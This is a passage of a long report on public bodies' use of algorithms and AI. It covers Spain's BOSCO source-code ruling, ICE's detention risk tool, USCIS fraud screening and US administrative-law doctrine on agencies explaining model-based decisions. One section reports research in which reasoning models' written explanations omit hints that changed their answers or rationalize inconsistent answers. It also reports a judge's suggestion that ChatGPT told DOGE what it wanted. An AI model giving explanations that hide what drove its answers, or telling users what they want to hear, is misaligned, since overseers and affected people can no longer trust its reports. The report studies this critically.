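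The judges concluded that a functional explanation was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether BOSCO followed the law. They did not decide whether Civio was right about the errors, but they rejected the government's claim that BOSCO was an auxiliary tool within an ordinary administrative procedure. They found that BOSCO made the decision, because suppliers had to follow its flag.

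Exemption 7(E) did not allow the judge in Sheridan to order release on the ground that the public interest outweighed the risk. This difference in law probably explains much of the difference in outcome, but the systems also differed. OPM was protecting background investigations, and hackers had already stolen similar records.

The judges stated that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, so another court could weigh the interests differently, especially if a private company owned the program. Civio (2025) therefore goes too far in writing that the ruling now applies to any algorithm public bodies use that affects citizens. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues for a firmer rule, under which official algorithms would have to be as transparent as regulations because they serve the same function. Under that rule, Civio would not have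 had to show that BOSCO was important enough to justify disclosure.

### Waiting for the code

The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code in September 2025. In its management report for that year, Civio wrote that it still had not received the code at the end of December and planned to seek enforcement in 2026. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, a page that collects the case documents, did not list the code in August 2026.

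Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 more at regional and local level.

If Civio receives the code, it will need to know which version it has. It first asked for the version in use in 2018, and the ministry may have changed the program since then. A corrected version would not show why BOSCO rejected someone seven years earlier. Civio would also have to trust that the files matched the program now running, unless the ministry could prove it, perhaps with cryptographic methods that don't require revealing the code.

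## What records won in lawsuits have shown

The US records lawsuit that best tested an agency's claims was over a spreadsheet of past decisions rather than the kind of code Civio asked for. The spreadsheet concerned the Risk Classification Assessment, a program ICE began using in 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain or release people they had arrested. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), an advocacy group, sued ICE for records in 2018, then used them in a second lawsuit that led a judge to restrict how ICE's New York office made these decisions.

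### A tool that could no longer recommend release

An officer using the tool asks a newly arrested person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more. The program then rates the person's flight risk and danger to the public. It originally produced one of four results: release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. Officers could override the result. Their decision matters because a person ICE detains may wait weeks or months to see an immigration judge.

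ICE removed the bond recommendation from the tool around 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017, leaving detention without bond as its only substantive recommendation. An ICE spokesman confirmed the 2017 change to Reuters in June 2018 and noted that staff could still override the tool.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (2018) quoted the spokesman in the FOIA request it sent the next month. It asked for the tool's questions, the weight given to each answer, and records of recent changes. It also asked for data on each custody decision by the New York and Buffalo offices since 2012, including the risk scores, the recommendation, and whether the officer and supervisor agreed with it. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, ICE denied the request and the group had to sue. It eventually obtained data from January 2013 to September 2019.

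### What ICE did with low-risk people

David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analyzed the New York office's cases for the NYCLU. The federal judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, quoted his results for people whom the tool had rated a low flight risk and a low danger:

| ICE's decision | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017, to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
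| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

The Intercept reported that the algorithm had recommended detention for 53 percent of low-risk people in the earlier period and 97 percent in the later one. According to Hausman's declaration, those figures are for ICE's final decisions, not the tool's recommendations. An officer could detain someone the tool had recommended releasing, so the 53 percent figure doesn't show how often the tool recommended detention.

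Low-risk people made up only about 6 percent of the office's cases in the earlier period and 5 percent in the later one. The share of everyone in the data whom ICE released or offered bond fell from about 29 percent to under 2 percent. The drop was probably less sudden than it looks, because Hellerstein put the share at around 40 percent for 2013 and 2014, so it must have fallen well before June 2017 to bring the earlier period's average down to 29 percent.

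The meaning of "low risk" may also have changed. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* says that ICE altered the tool to rate many people as high risk no matter how long they had lived in the country. If so, the 322 people in the later group had passed a stricter test than the earlier 874, so the risk they posed is a weaker explanation for their detention.

### ICE's denial and the injunction

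The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, filed *Velesaca v. Wolf* in February 2020. They argued that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a "No-Release Policy", although the law required it to consider each person individually. ICE denied having such a policy and didn't argue that one would be legal, so the case depended mainly on whether the policy existed.

William Joyce, the office's deputy director, swore that officers reviewed each case individually. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 were of people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. He also said that more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. If ICE had started arresting people who posed a greater risk, releases could have fallen without a change in policy.

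Hellerstein rejected this explanation because ICE had not shown that either factor changed sharply around 2017. Other data in the case showed that arrests of people with no criminal background had increased. ICE also pointed out that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors, and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein replied that neither trend explained why the office was refusing release to so many more people, and wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

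On March 31, 2020, the judge ordered the office to stop using any release practice stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017. This was a preliminary injunction, so he had found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. He refused a separate request concerning people with disabilities. The plaintiffs had no data showing that ICE ignored disabilities, and Joyce had sworn that officers took them into account.

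The spreadsheet was good evidence of a pattern, but it couldn't show whether ICE should have released a particular person. José Velesaca, the lead plaintiff, had two drunk-driving convictions. Five days after he sued, an immigration judge denied him bond because of them.

### Whether ICE complied

ICE appealed in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Judith Almodovar, an official in ICE's New York office, then testified in a deposition that ICE had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply with the injunction. The ACLU says the office was still using the 2017 version of the tool. The NYCLU could not have learned this from its spreadsheet, which ended six months before the injunction.

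The parties settled in 2022. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE still disputed the allegations and said it had never had a No-Release Policy. Under the settlement, officers must consider release for everyone it covers and record their assessment of each person. ICE must also report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers, who can therefore check its compliance without filing a new FOIA request each time.

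The plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court in March 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025), they said that ICE's New York office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge later ordered ICE to develop a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the three-year monitoring period by a day for every day ICE fails to comply.

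### What the data could not settle

ICE had acknowledged that the tool existed, but the data seriously undermined its claim that, as a safeguard, officers considered each person individually. Although officers can review files one by one and still detain nearly everyone, ICE couldn't explain why so many more of those reviews had begun to end in detention.

The tool's role is less clear. The Intercept reported that since 2017 the New York office had departed from the tool's advice less than 1 percent of the time. Officers may have deferred to the software, or managers may have decided to detain nearly everyone and changed the software to match. Either explanation would produce much the same agreement rate.

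All ICE offices used the tool, so comparing them would help explain the rise in detention in New York. If detention rose much less elsewhere after the same software change, a local policy would be the better explanation. The data may become available. TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement records, won a court order requiring ICE and Customs and Border Protection to release case-by-case data on arrests, detention and deportation.

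The spreadsheet also didn't show whether the tool's risk ratings were accurate. Checking that would require data on how many people in each risk category missed hearings or committed crimes after release, which the NYCLU had not requested. According to the 2020 complaint, immigration judges released on bond about 40 percent of the detainees who had a full bond hearing. That suggests ICE was detaining many people unnecessarily, but the judges were also predicting what detainees would do if released.

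The lawsuit also did not make the tool's workings public. In 2020 an NYCLU lawyer told The Intercept that ICE had been "anything but transparent" about the algorithm. She said detainees received a basic form with ICE's decision to detain them, but not their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation.

### Asylum Text Analytics

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides many asylum claims, developed Asylum Text Analytics to look for copied stories. DHS said the tool scanned the narrative sections of applications for "common language patterns" that could indicate fraud. Mijente, an immigrant rights group, wrote in June 2024 that the tool did more than this, determining "which applications are deemed fraudulent".

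In the summer of 2024, Mijente, Pangea Legal Services and Just Futures Law asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for records about its AI, including impact assessments and checks of accuracy, reliability and bias, according to Mead in *Accountability in Immigration*. They received none, and on October 3, 2024, they filed *Pangea Legal Services v. USCIS*. Kreighbaum (2024), in *Immigrant Groups Sue DHS for Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*, reports that the groups alleged there was no evidence that DHS told people when it used AI to decide on their benefits or offered them a way to challenge the result. DHS did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

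The records DHS released include the internal tool counts for ICE and Customs and Border Protection, and USCIS training materials. Mackler found from these records that USCIS expanded the tool nationwide before anyone had approved its privacy assessment. The records also show that USCIS doesn't tell applicants when the tool flags them, and that officers need special authorization before raising its findings in an interview. The tool looks for patterns in individual cases and across the lawyers and others who prepare applications.

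The finding about the privacy assessment is the easiest to verify, because it depends only on the dates of the expansion and the approval. The finding is good evidence that USCIS skipped a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the tool misused anyone's information. Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information* mentions a public assessment of the application DHS used to run the tool, but this doesn't disprove the finding, because that assessment could have come after the expansion or covered only the underlying software.

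Mackler describes a smaller role for the tool than Mijente did, since a flag leads to more scrutiny rather than an automatic denial. Even so, applicants may have no chance to explain a match, which could easily have an innocent cause, such as two people using the same translator. USCIS may reasonably want to stop officers from confronting people with unverified matches. But if an officer can consider a match without mentioning it, the restriction mainly hurts the applicant.

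Mackler doesn't report an error rate or say how many flagged applications turned out to be fraudulent. In December 2022, Refugees International, an advocacy group for displaced people, asked how DHS trained the tool, how officers used its reports, and how it affected applicants who had no lawyer or weren't fluent in English. The group still had no answer when it sued two years later. Shah wrote in Tech Policy Press that the tool may already have been shut down by then.

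### Lawsuits still under way

In June 2026 Just Futures Law sued ICE and DHS for records about two ICE systems, ImmigrationOS and Palantir's ELITE. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* reports that the group wants contracts, training materials, ICE presentations and unredacted messages between ICE and Palantir. The lawsuit was still under way in August, according to Mackler.

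These records could help settle the dispute over ELITE's risk classification. A contract or technical manual might show whether AI produces the confidence score for each address. In an Oregon case, an ICE officer has already given some evidence of the score's role, testifying that agents would not go to a house if the likelihood that the person lived there was only about 10 percent.

Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes a filing that more than 20 state attorneys general made in another lawsuit in July 2026. According to the filing, officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed the data to Palantir. That doesn't establish that ICE used the data in ELITE. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, is suing ICE and four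 other agencies for records on how they use personal data in Palantir systems, and it lists the case as open.

Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, is suing the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the State Department for records on their use of generative AI. Its *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* says the group is asking about HUD's use of AI to propose repealing regulations and the State Department's use of it to monitor student visa holders. The group also wants to know whether either department used AI to assess employees' political alignment or choose whom to fire. The departments had produced nothing in response to requests dating back to March 2025. A year after the first requests, the timeline in Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* listed the complaint but no ruling or release of records.

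Democracy Forward has had more success with the Department of Veterans Affairs. The group says the department's records confirm the use of AI to identify guidance documents to repeal because they don't fit the administration's agenda. In the records, the department's chief AI officer also acknowledged that it had very few AI experts. The records support the claim that the department uses AI for this purpose, but Democracy Forward notes that the department has not disclosed which tools it uses, how staff prompt them, or whether anyone checks the results.

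### Delays, redactions and the choice of cases

The injunction came 20 months after the NYCLU's first request, and the tool had been unable to recommend release for most of the three years before the ruling. TRAC sued in December 2023, and its court victory only required the agencies to begin producing data. Agencies sometimes answer a letter without a lawsuit. Fortune reports that DHS's AI chief wrote to Just Futures Law with some of the inputs to Hurricane Score, ICE's model for predicting who will abscond. These inputs included the number of violations, the length of time in the monitoring program, and whether the person had a travel document.

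Old records can prove what an agency did at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what it does now, because it may have since changed the software or its instructions to staff. The Almodovar deposition was useful in *Velesaca* because it gave the plaintiffs current information from someone who knew how the office worked.

FOIA exemptions also affect some kinds of records more than others. Removing names from the ICE spreadsheet would not have changed Hausman's percentages, but a redaction in a message between ICE and Palantir could hide the one sentence that explains what a score means. The NYCLU reduced this problem by asking for an identifier for each officer, which didn't have to be a name. An analyst can use these identifiers to check whether every officer's release rate fell at the same time, as it probably would under an office-wide policy.

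Plaintiffs choose which agencies to sue and often which documents to publicize, so the lawsuits can't show how common such problems are across the government. Mijente had published a report attacking DHS's use of AI before it joined the *Pangea* requests. A plaintiff's motives don't make its data wrong, however, and ICE could have challenged Hausman's figures in court. Readers would need the *Pangea* training materials themselves to check whether Mackler's account leaves out anything that favors USCIS.

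## The duty to give reasons

Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can ask a judge to cancel it because the agency has not justified it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this test, known as arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge asks whether the agency's explanation supports what it did. A judge in a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) case decides only whether the agency must release a record, often relying on an official's declaration.

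The APA covers federal agencies and generally only their final decisions. If a federal agency used the invented fraud score, a claimant whose payment stopped for nine days might have nothing to challenge until a caseworker denied her claim.

### Three Supreme Court cases

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, citing rules it believed earlier court decisions had set. The Supreme Court found no such rules in those decisions. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court refused to consider them because courts must judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. An agency therefore can't defend its denial of a claim with a reason its lawyers found after the claimant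 sued.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the main authority on what makes an agency's action arbitrary. Regulators had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement because drivers could detach most of the planned belts. The Court held that they should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Its action is normally arbitrary if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion.

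Suppose the benefits agency justified its fraud score by saying it is 98 percent accurate. The agency would have ignored the fact that five of every seven people the score flags are honest. A judge could call that fact an important aspect of the problem without knowing anything about how the software works.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court considered a reason that would have been adequate if it had been true. The Commerce Secretary had added a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start of his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court rejected the explanation as contrived by five votes to four. It added that an agency may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one, so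 a challenger has to show a real mismatch between the explanation and the decision.

### Explaining a computer model

Agencies used computer models long before machine learning. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency relying on a model must explain the model's assumptions and methods, and must defend them in full if someone challenges them. Applying that requirement in 2007, the same court struck down parts of a regulation on truck drivers' hours because regulators hadn't explained how they had calculated the risk of a crash late in a long shift.

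A court can also reject an agency's use of a model because of how the model performs after the agency adopts it. *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998) concerned a laboratory test for predicting how much poison would leak from treated smelter waste. Far more leaked at the disposal site than the test had predicted. The agency knew this and kept using the test, and the court held that doing so was arbitrary. For someone challenging an AI system, outcomes from actual use may be better evidence than a technical critique of the design.

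But judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions. The Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) that a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The duty to explain a model is therefore easier to enforce when the agency has explained nothing than when it has given a debatable explanation.

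### What the judge gets to see

A judge normally reviews a decision on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. The agency compiles this record itself, and courts presume it has done so properly. If the benefits agency left the fraud score out of the record, the judge might review a denied claim without learning that software had flagged it.

A challenger can ask the judge to order the agency to complete the record if there is good reason to think the agency considered documents that it left out of the record. To go beyond the record, for example by questioning officials under oath, a challenger usually has to make a strong showing of bad faith. In the census case, the Supreme Court thought the trial judge had allowed such questioning too early, but it accepted the results because documents later added to the record justified the questioning.

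Some judges have treated AI use as part of the administrative record. In a lawsuit over terminated health research grants, *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* by William Young (2025), a federal judge in Boston, granted a request for material on AI use. Young also ordered the release of the termination forms, saying that "guidance" is not "deliberation". The order is weak authority for other cases because it is only a few lines long and doesn't explain what an agency must include about an AI tool.

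An agency can only produce records it has kept. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that using an AI platform does not automatically create a federal record, Government Executive (2026) reports. Whether a prompt or an answer counts as one depends on such things as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. National Archives guidance discusses ordinary uses such as drafting a document or summarizing a meeting. Under this approach, an official who asks a chatbot for advice on which claims to deny should keep the exchange. But whether it is kept long enough for a judge to see it may depend on whether the official thinks she relied on the answer.

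### The argument against opaque AI

Critics argue that an agency cannot meet the duty to give reasons if it relies on software whose workings nobody can explain. The argument has five steps:

1. An agency must disclose the reasons it acted on, and a court may uphold the action only on those reasons.
2. When an agency acts on a model's output, whatever produced the output is part of the agency's reasons.
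3. With an opaque model, nobody can tell which factors produced a particular output or how much each one counted.
4. The agency therefore can't disclose its actual reasons, or show that it considered what Congress required and nothing that Congress excluded.
5. Its action is therefore arbitrary.

A commentary in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, defends the idea behind the argument. According to the commentary, officials are expected under the APA to justify their decisions through discernible logic, but the software detects patterns in ways people often can't follow.

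Whether the argument succeeds depends a lot on how an agency uses the output. *Machine Rulemaking*, an unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives an invented example in which a model flags a high risk of violations among companies that lend out securities for short periods. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission check past enforcement cases, find the same pattern and write a rule. They can defend the rule without mentioning the model, because their reason for the rule is the evidence it led them to.

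The claim about opacity is also too broad. A score that adds 20 points for a new bank account isn't opaque, even if software chose the number. With a more complicated model, staff can change one fact in a file and see whether the output changes. This shows whether that fact mattered in that file, though it doesn't reveal everything the model does.

### Coglianese and Lehr, and Averill

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that an agency does not have to explain each output of an AI model. *Machine Rulemaking* describes their view that an agency can satisfy a court by explaining what the model is for, what data it learned from, how engineers designed it and how well it did in tests. They point out that courts already defer to agencies on technical matters. They also argue that the Administrative Procedure Act has never required anyone to "peer into the minds of government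 administrators", so it should not require an agency to trace every step inside a model.

The comparison with officials is partly right. A judge reviewing a caseworker's denial reads her written explanation and doesn't examine her brain. But the caseworker must explain that particular denial in writing, and evidence about her training and usual accuracy would not replace the explanation.

Cameron Averill addresses this gap by distinguishing an agency's reasons for adopting an algorithm from its reasons for a particular decision. Averill thinks algorithms should be compared with the rules, guidance and internal procedures that agencies have long used to make decisions consistent and quick. Critics tend to compare them instead with an ideal official who considers every file on its merits. A benefits agency could, for example, order staff to hold every payment to a bank account less than a week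 old. That policy would delay payments to some honest people, and the agency would defend it by explaining why it works well overall. On this view, at least some algorithms should survive review for the same reason.

Averill is right that agencies often gave people no individual attention before they had AI. The comparison works less well for the person affected, because she can read a written policy and point out that her account is eight days old, but with a learned score she may not know which facts to dispute. An agency that relies on this comparison should have to give her something equally useful, such as the facts that raised her score the most.

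### A sound design and an arbitrary output

*Machine Rulemaking* accepts that an agency can probably satisfy the APA formally by describing a model's design, training and testing, but objects that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. In its main example, the Food and Drug Administration trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that oral drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients are very likely to harm children. Nobody at the agency knows why, and past data don't confirm it, but the model has done well in tests, so the agency requires extra testing of all such drugs.

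If Congress told the agency to consider three factors, engineers could give the model data on all three, but the model might still put nearly all its weight on two of them or infer a forbidden fourth factor from the data. Amazon's abandoned hiring software shows that this can happen. It learned from mostly male résumés and began to penalize any that included the word "women's". Amazon's engineers corrected the terms they noticed but could not guarantee that the software wouldn't find other ways to discriminate.

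The note also expresses doubt that judges can review the design. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a judge reviewed a model of the beluga whale population in Cook Inlet. Its variables stood for things he could understand, such as killer whales eating belugas. With machine learning, the note warns, the parties might dispute which mathematical procedure engineers used to train the model. This worry seems exaggerated, because judges would seldom need to settle that question. They could ask which cases the agency tested the model on, how often it was wrong and for whom.

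Test results can mislead judges too. The note also describes a model that the Social Security Administration uses to approve the strongest disability claims and delay the weakest. The model was trained on past decisions, and in tests it was as accurate as human decision-makers in the cases where its confidence was highest. If "accurate" means that it matched earlier decisions, the tests would not reveal a mistake that officials had been making for years.

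The note proposes moving some of the scrutiny to the period after an agency adopts a model, when outsiders can see how it performs. *Columbia Falls* suggests that courts would accept such evidence. Many models change only when staff retrain them, so an agency could keep each version and its results. But someone has to collect the outcomes, and the agency usually has them.

### The 2026 argument about improper factors

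In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, Arvind Salem responds to the comparison between models and minds by accepting that officials can hide their real reasons too. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency is not allowed to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but its staff could do so, even unconsciously, and then write an explanation that leaves costs out. Courts respond by policing the agency's procedures. Salem argues that courts tolerate this imperfect solution because agencies can't operate without people, as they can without AI. Officials also swear an oath and have whistleblower protection if they report what really happened.

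He adds that agencies often buy their AI, and that the vendor's license may keep the training data secret. Large language models learn partly from internet forums, which contain racist remarks. In his view, an agency that relies on such a model is in some respect considering race.

That last step needs more evidence. An official who has read racist posts doesn't necessarily base decisions on them, and neither does a model trained on them. A fair test would give the model many pairs of files that differ only in a detail suggesting race, and compare the results. Salem is more persuasive about the agency's position. If the agency bought the model without learning what was in the training data and never ran such a test, it can't honestly assure a judge that race played no part.

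Other writers think the level of scrutiny should depend on the task. One article in Notice & Comment argues that AI raises fewer concerns when experts use it to summarize documents or retrieve facts with their sources, and that courts should examine the model more closely as its role becomes more substantive. Another Notice & Comment piece says agencies should explain how they chose the model, prompted it and validated its outputs, and why they consider the results reliable. It argues that approving an error-prone tool's output without that explanation is arbitrary.

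Some uses are hard to place on this scale. The National Law Review describes a tool that the Environmental Protection Agency uses to rank scientific papers for its reviews of air quality standards. Ranking resembles retrieval, but if an important study is ranked so low that nobody reads it, the agency may have ignored an important aspect of the problem. The agency doesn't classify the tool as high-impact.

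### Whether a model's explanation is the real one

An agency might try to get around opacity by asking the AI to explain its answer. Salem warns that the reason a model produces may not be the reason behind the answer. He doesn't cite experiments, but researchers have tested this.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the remaining cases,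 a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and then whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both and invented supporting arguments each time. They found this rationalization in 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

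Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly in one experiment and very well in the other. The experiments measured different things, since a model can be consistent and still leave out an influence on its answer. Companies have replaced all of these models, so an agency shouldn't apply their percentages to a system it uses today. The experiments are still good evidence that a fluent explanation can omit the fact that changed the result. An agency that relies on such explanations should run the same kind of test on its own system, which requires little more than changing the input and asking again.

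### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship and public history. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, ran the terminations. Scholars and their associations sued. Colleen McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, set out the evidence in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

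NEH staff had already rated their grants for connections to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the president opposed. For each grant that staff had marked as not applicable, Justin Fox of DOGE pasted a short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

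ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the preservation of old Boston Pops recordings. Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets of grants to cancel. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later agreed under oath that some of them made no sense. He had asked DOGE to spare grants with no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

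The grantees learned none of this from their termination notices. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It cited an executive order about eliminating activities that no statute requires. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The notice carried McDonald's name, but DOGE had written and sent it.

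The government's first administrative record didn't mention them either. Its 27 documents, all from NEH, contained nothing about how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record, which includes everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". Days later, McMahon (2025) wrote in an order in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government had not reviewed the files of everyone involved in good faith. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence about ChatGPT. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government withheld another 96 as privileged until she ordered their release in February.

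After reading the new documents and testimony, McMahon reached a different result on one claim. In July 2025 she had found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. In May 2026 she ruled that DOGE had acted without that authority.

The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only supplied context. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Looking for cases where officials overruled the software is a useful way to test a claim that it only advises. McMahon did not need to know how ChatGPT reached its answers, because she could judge what people had done with them.

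The judge ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that they exceeded DOGE's authority. She did not decide whether they were arbitrary and capricious, because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had put in doubt whether her court could hear APA claims over terminated grants, and the plaintiffs could get the same relief without those claims. The decision is therefore not a precedent on whether an agency using AI has given adequate reasons. The government appealed in July 2026, and the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the appeal as still under consideration.

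It is less clear how many grants were terminated because of ChatGPT's answers. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE had identified as related to DEI and terminated for that reason. But DOGE listed about 1,477 for cancellation and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, so a "no" from ChatGPT would probably not have saved many. She also suggested that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and answered accordingly. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, for example by submitting the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question.

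Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* calls the exchange with ChatGPT a kind of smoking gun, extremely rare in constitutional cases. DOGE had already partly disclosed its motive in May 2025, when it announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", so the records were more valuable for showing who had made the decisions and how little they had read. Plaintiffs can't count on finding such evidence. Fox typed his question in plain English and kept the answers in a spreadsheet, but a fraud-scoring system records only a number unless the agency has chosen to log more.

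### Checking a single explanation

Most people affected by a system get one letter and are not involved in a lawsuit. In the earlier example, the agency tells a claimant that it is holding her payment because she changed her bank account twice in a month. She can check whether she did, and a lawyer can tell her whether the agency may hold a payment for that reason. Sometimes the stated reason is enough to expose a mistake. Salem describes an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". That explanation was presumably accurate, and anyone who read it could see the mistake.

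But the claimant can't tell whether the bank account was the real reason or one a caseworker picked from a menu afterwards, because the letter would read the same either way.

She would need something to compare it with. Suppose 300 other claimants changed their accounts twice that month and the agency held only 20 of their payments. The letter would be incomplete at best, because something else must separate those 20 from the other 280. Or the agency could score her claim again as if she had never changed her account. If the score stayed above 80, the changes were not needed to trigger the hold. She can't run either check alone, because the agency has the other files and the software.

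The letter still has some value as evidence, because it commits the agency to an account that later records, such as the logs, may contradict. She can learn much less from it about the system's accuracy, since the reason given for one hold can be true whatever the system's error rate. A sentence about human review also doesn't prove that the review took place.

If someone challenging an agency's decision proves that the stated reason was false or inadequate, a court will often send the decision back to the agency instead of ordering it to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost the *Chenery* case in the Supreme Court in 1943, reconsidered it, and reached the same result with a better explanation. The Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

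## The right to recompute a result

A claimant who can't tell whether an agency's stated reason is the real one may still be able to check the number the decision was based on. Recomputation means running the same method on the same data to see whether it produces the stated result. This requires the method, the inputs the agency used, and a way to run the method on them.

An explanation of a result doesn't show that the result was calculated correctly. Recomputing it checks the calculation, but not whether the method is any good. Suppose a system gives a claim a fraud score of 84. Recomputing the score could confirm the 84 without showing whether claims that score 84 are usually fraudulent.

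### A missing eight hours

Suppose a state uses a published formula to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person gets each week. An assessor scores the help the person needs with getting out of bed, using the toilet and eating, from 0 (none) to 3 (total). The formula is:

hours = 8 + 4 × (bed + toilet + eating), plus 4 if the person lives alone

The assessor scores a woman who lives alone at 3 for bed, 2 for toilet and 0 for eating. The formula gives 8 + 20 + 4, or 32 hours, but the state's system returns 24.

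The missing eight hours are worth two points, or one point and the addition for living alone. She therefore knows roughly what to look for when she asks for the inputs the software used:

| Input | Assessor's form | Software's record |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 3 | 3 |
| Toilet | 2 | 0 |
| Eating | 0 | 0 |
| Lives alone | Yes | Yes |
| Weekly hours | 32 | 24 |

The toilet score never reached the software, which treats a blank as 0. Entering the 2 brings the result back to 32.

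If the two columns had matched, the fault would have been in the program, which might contain an old version of the formula. If the form itself had produced 24, the calculation would have been right, and she would have had to dispute the assessor's scores or the formula. She also can't learn from recomputation whether 32 hours is enough care.

### Houston's teacher scores

The main US cases on recomputation involve state and local agencies, which the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover. The plaintiffs relied instead on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before a government takes away someone's property. "Property" can include a benefit the person already receives or a job under contract.

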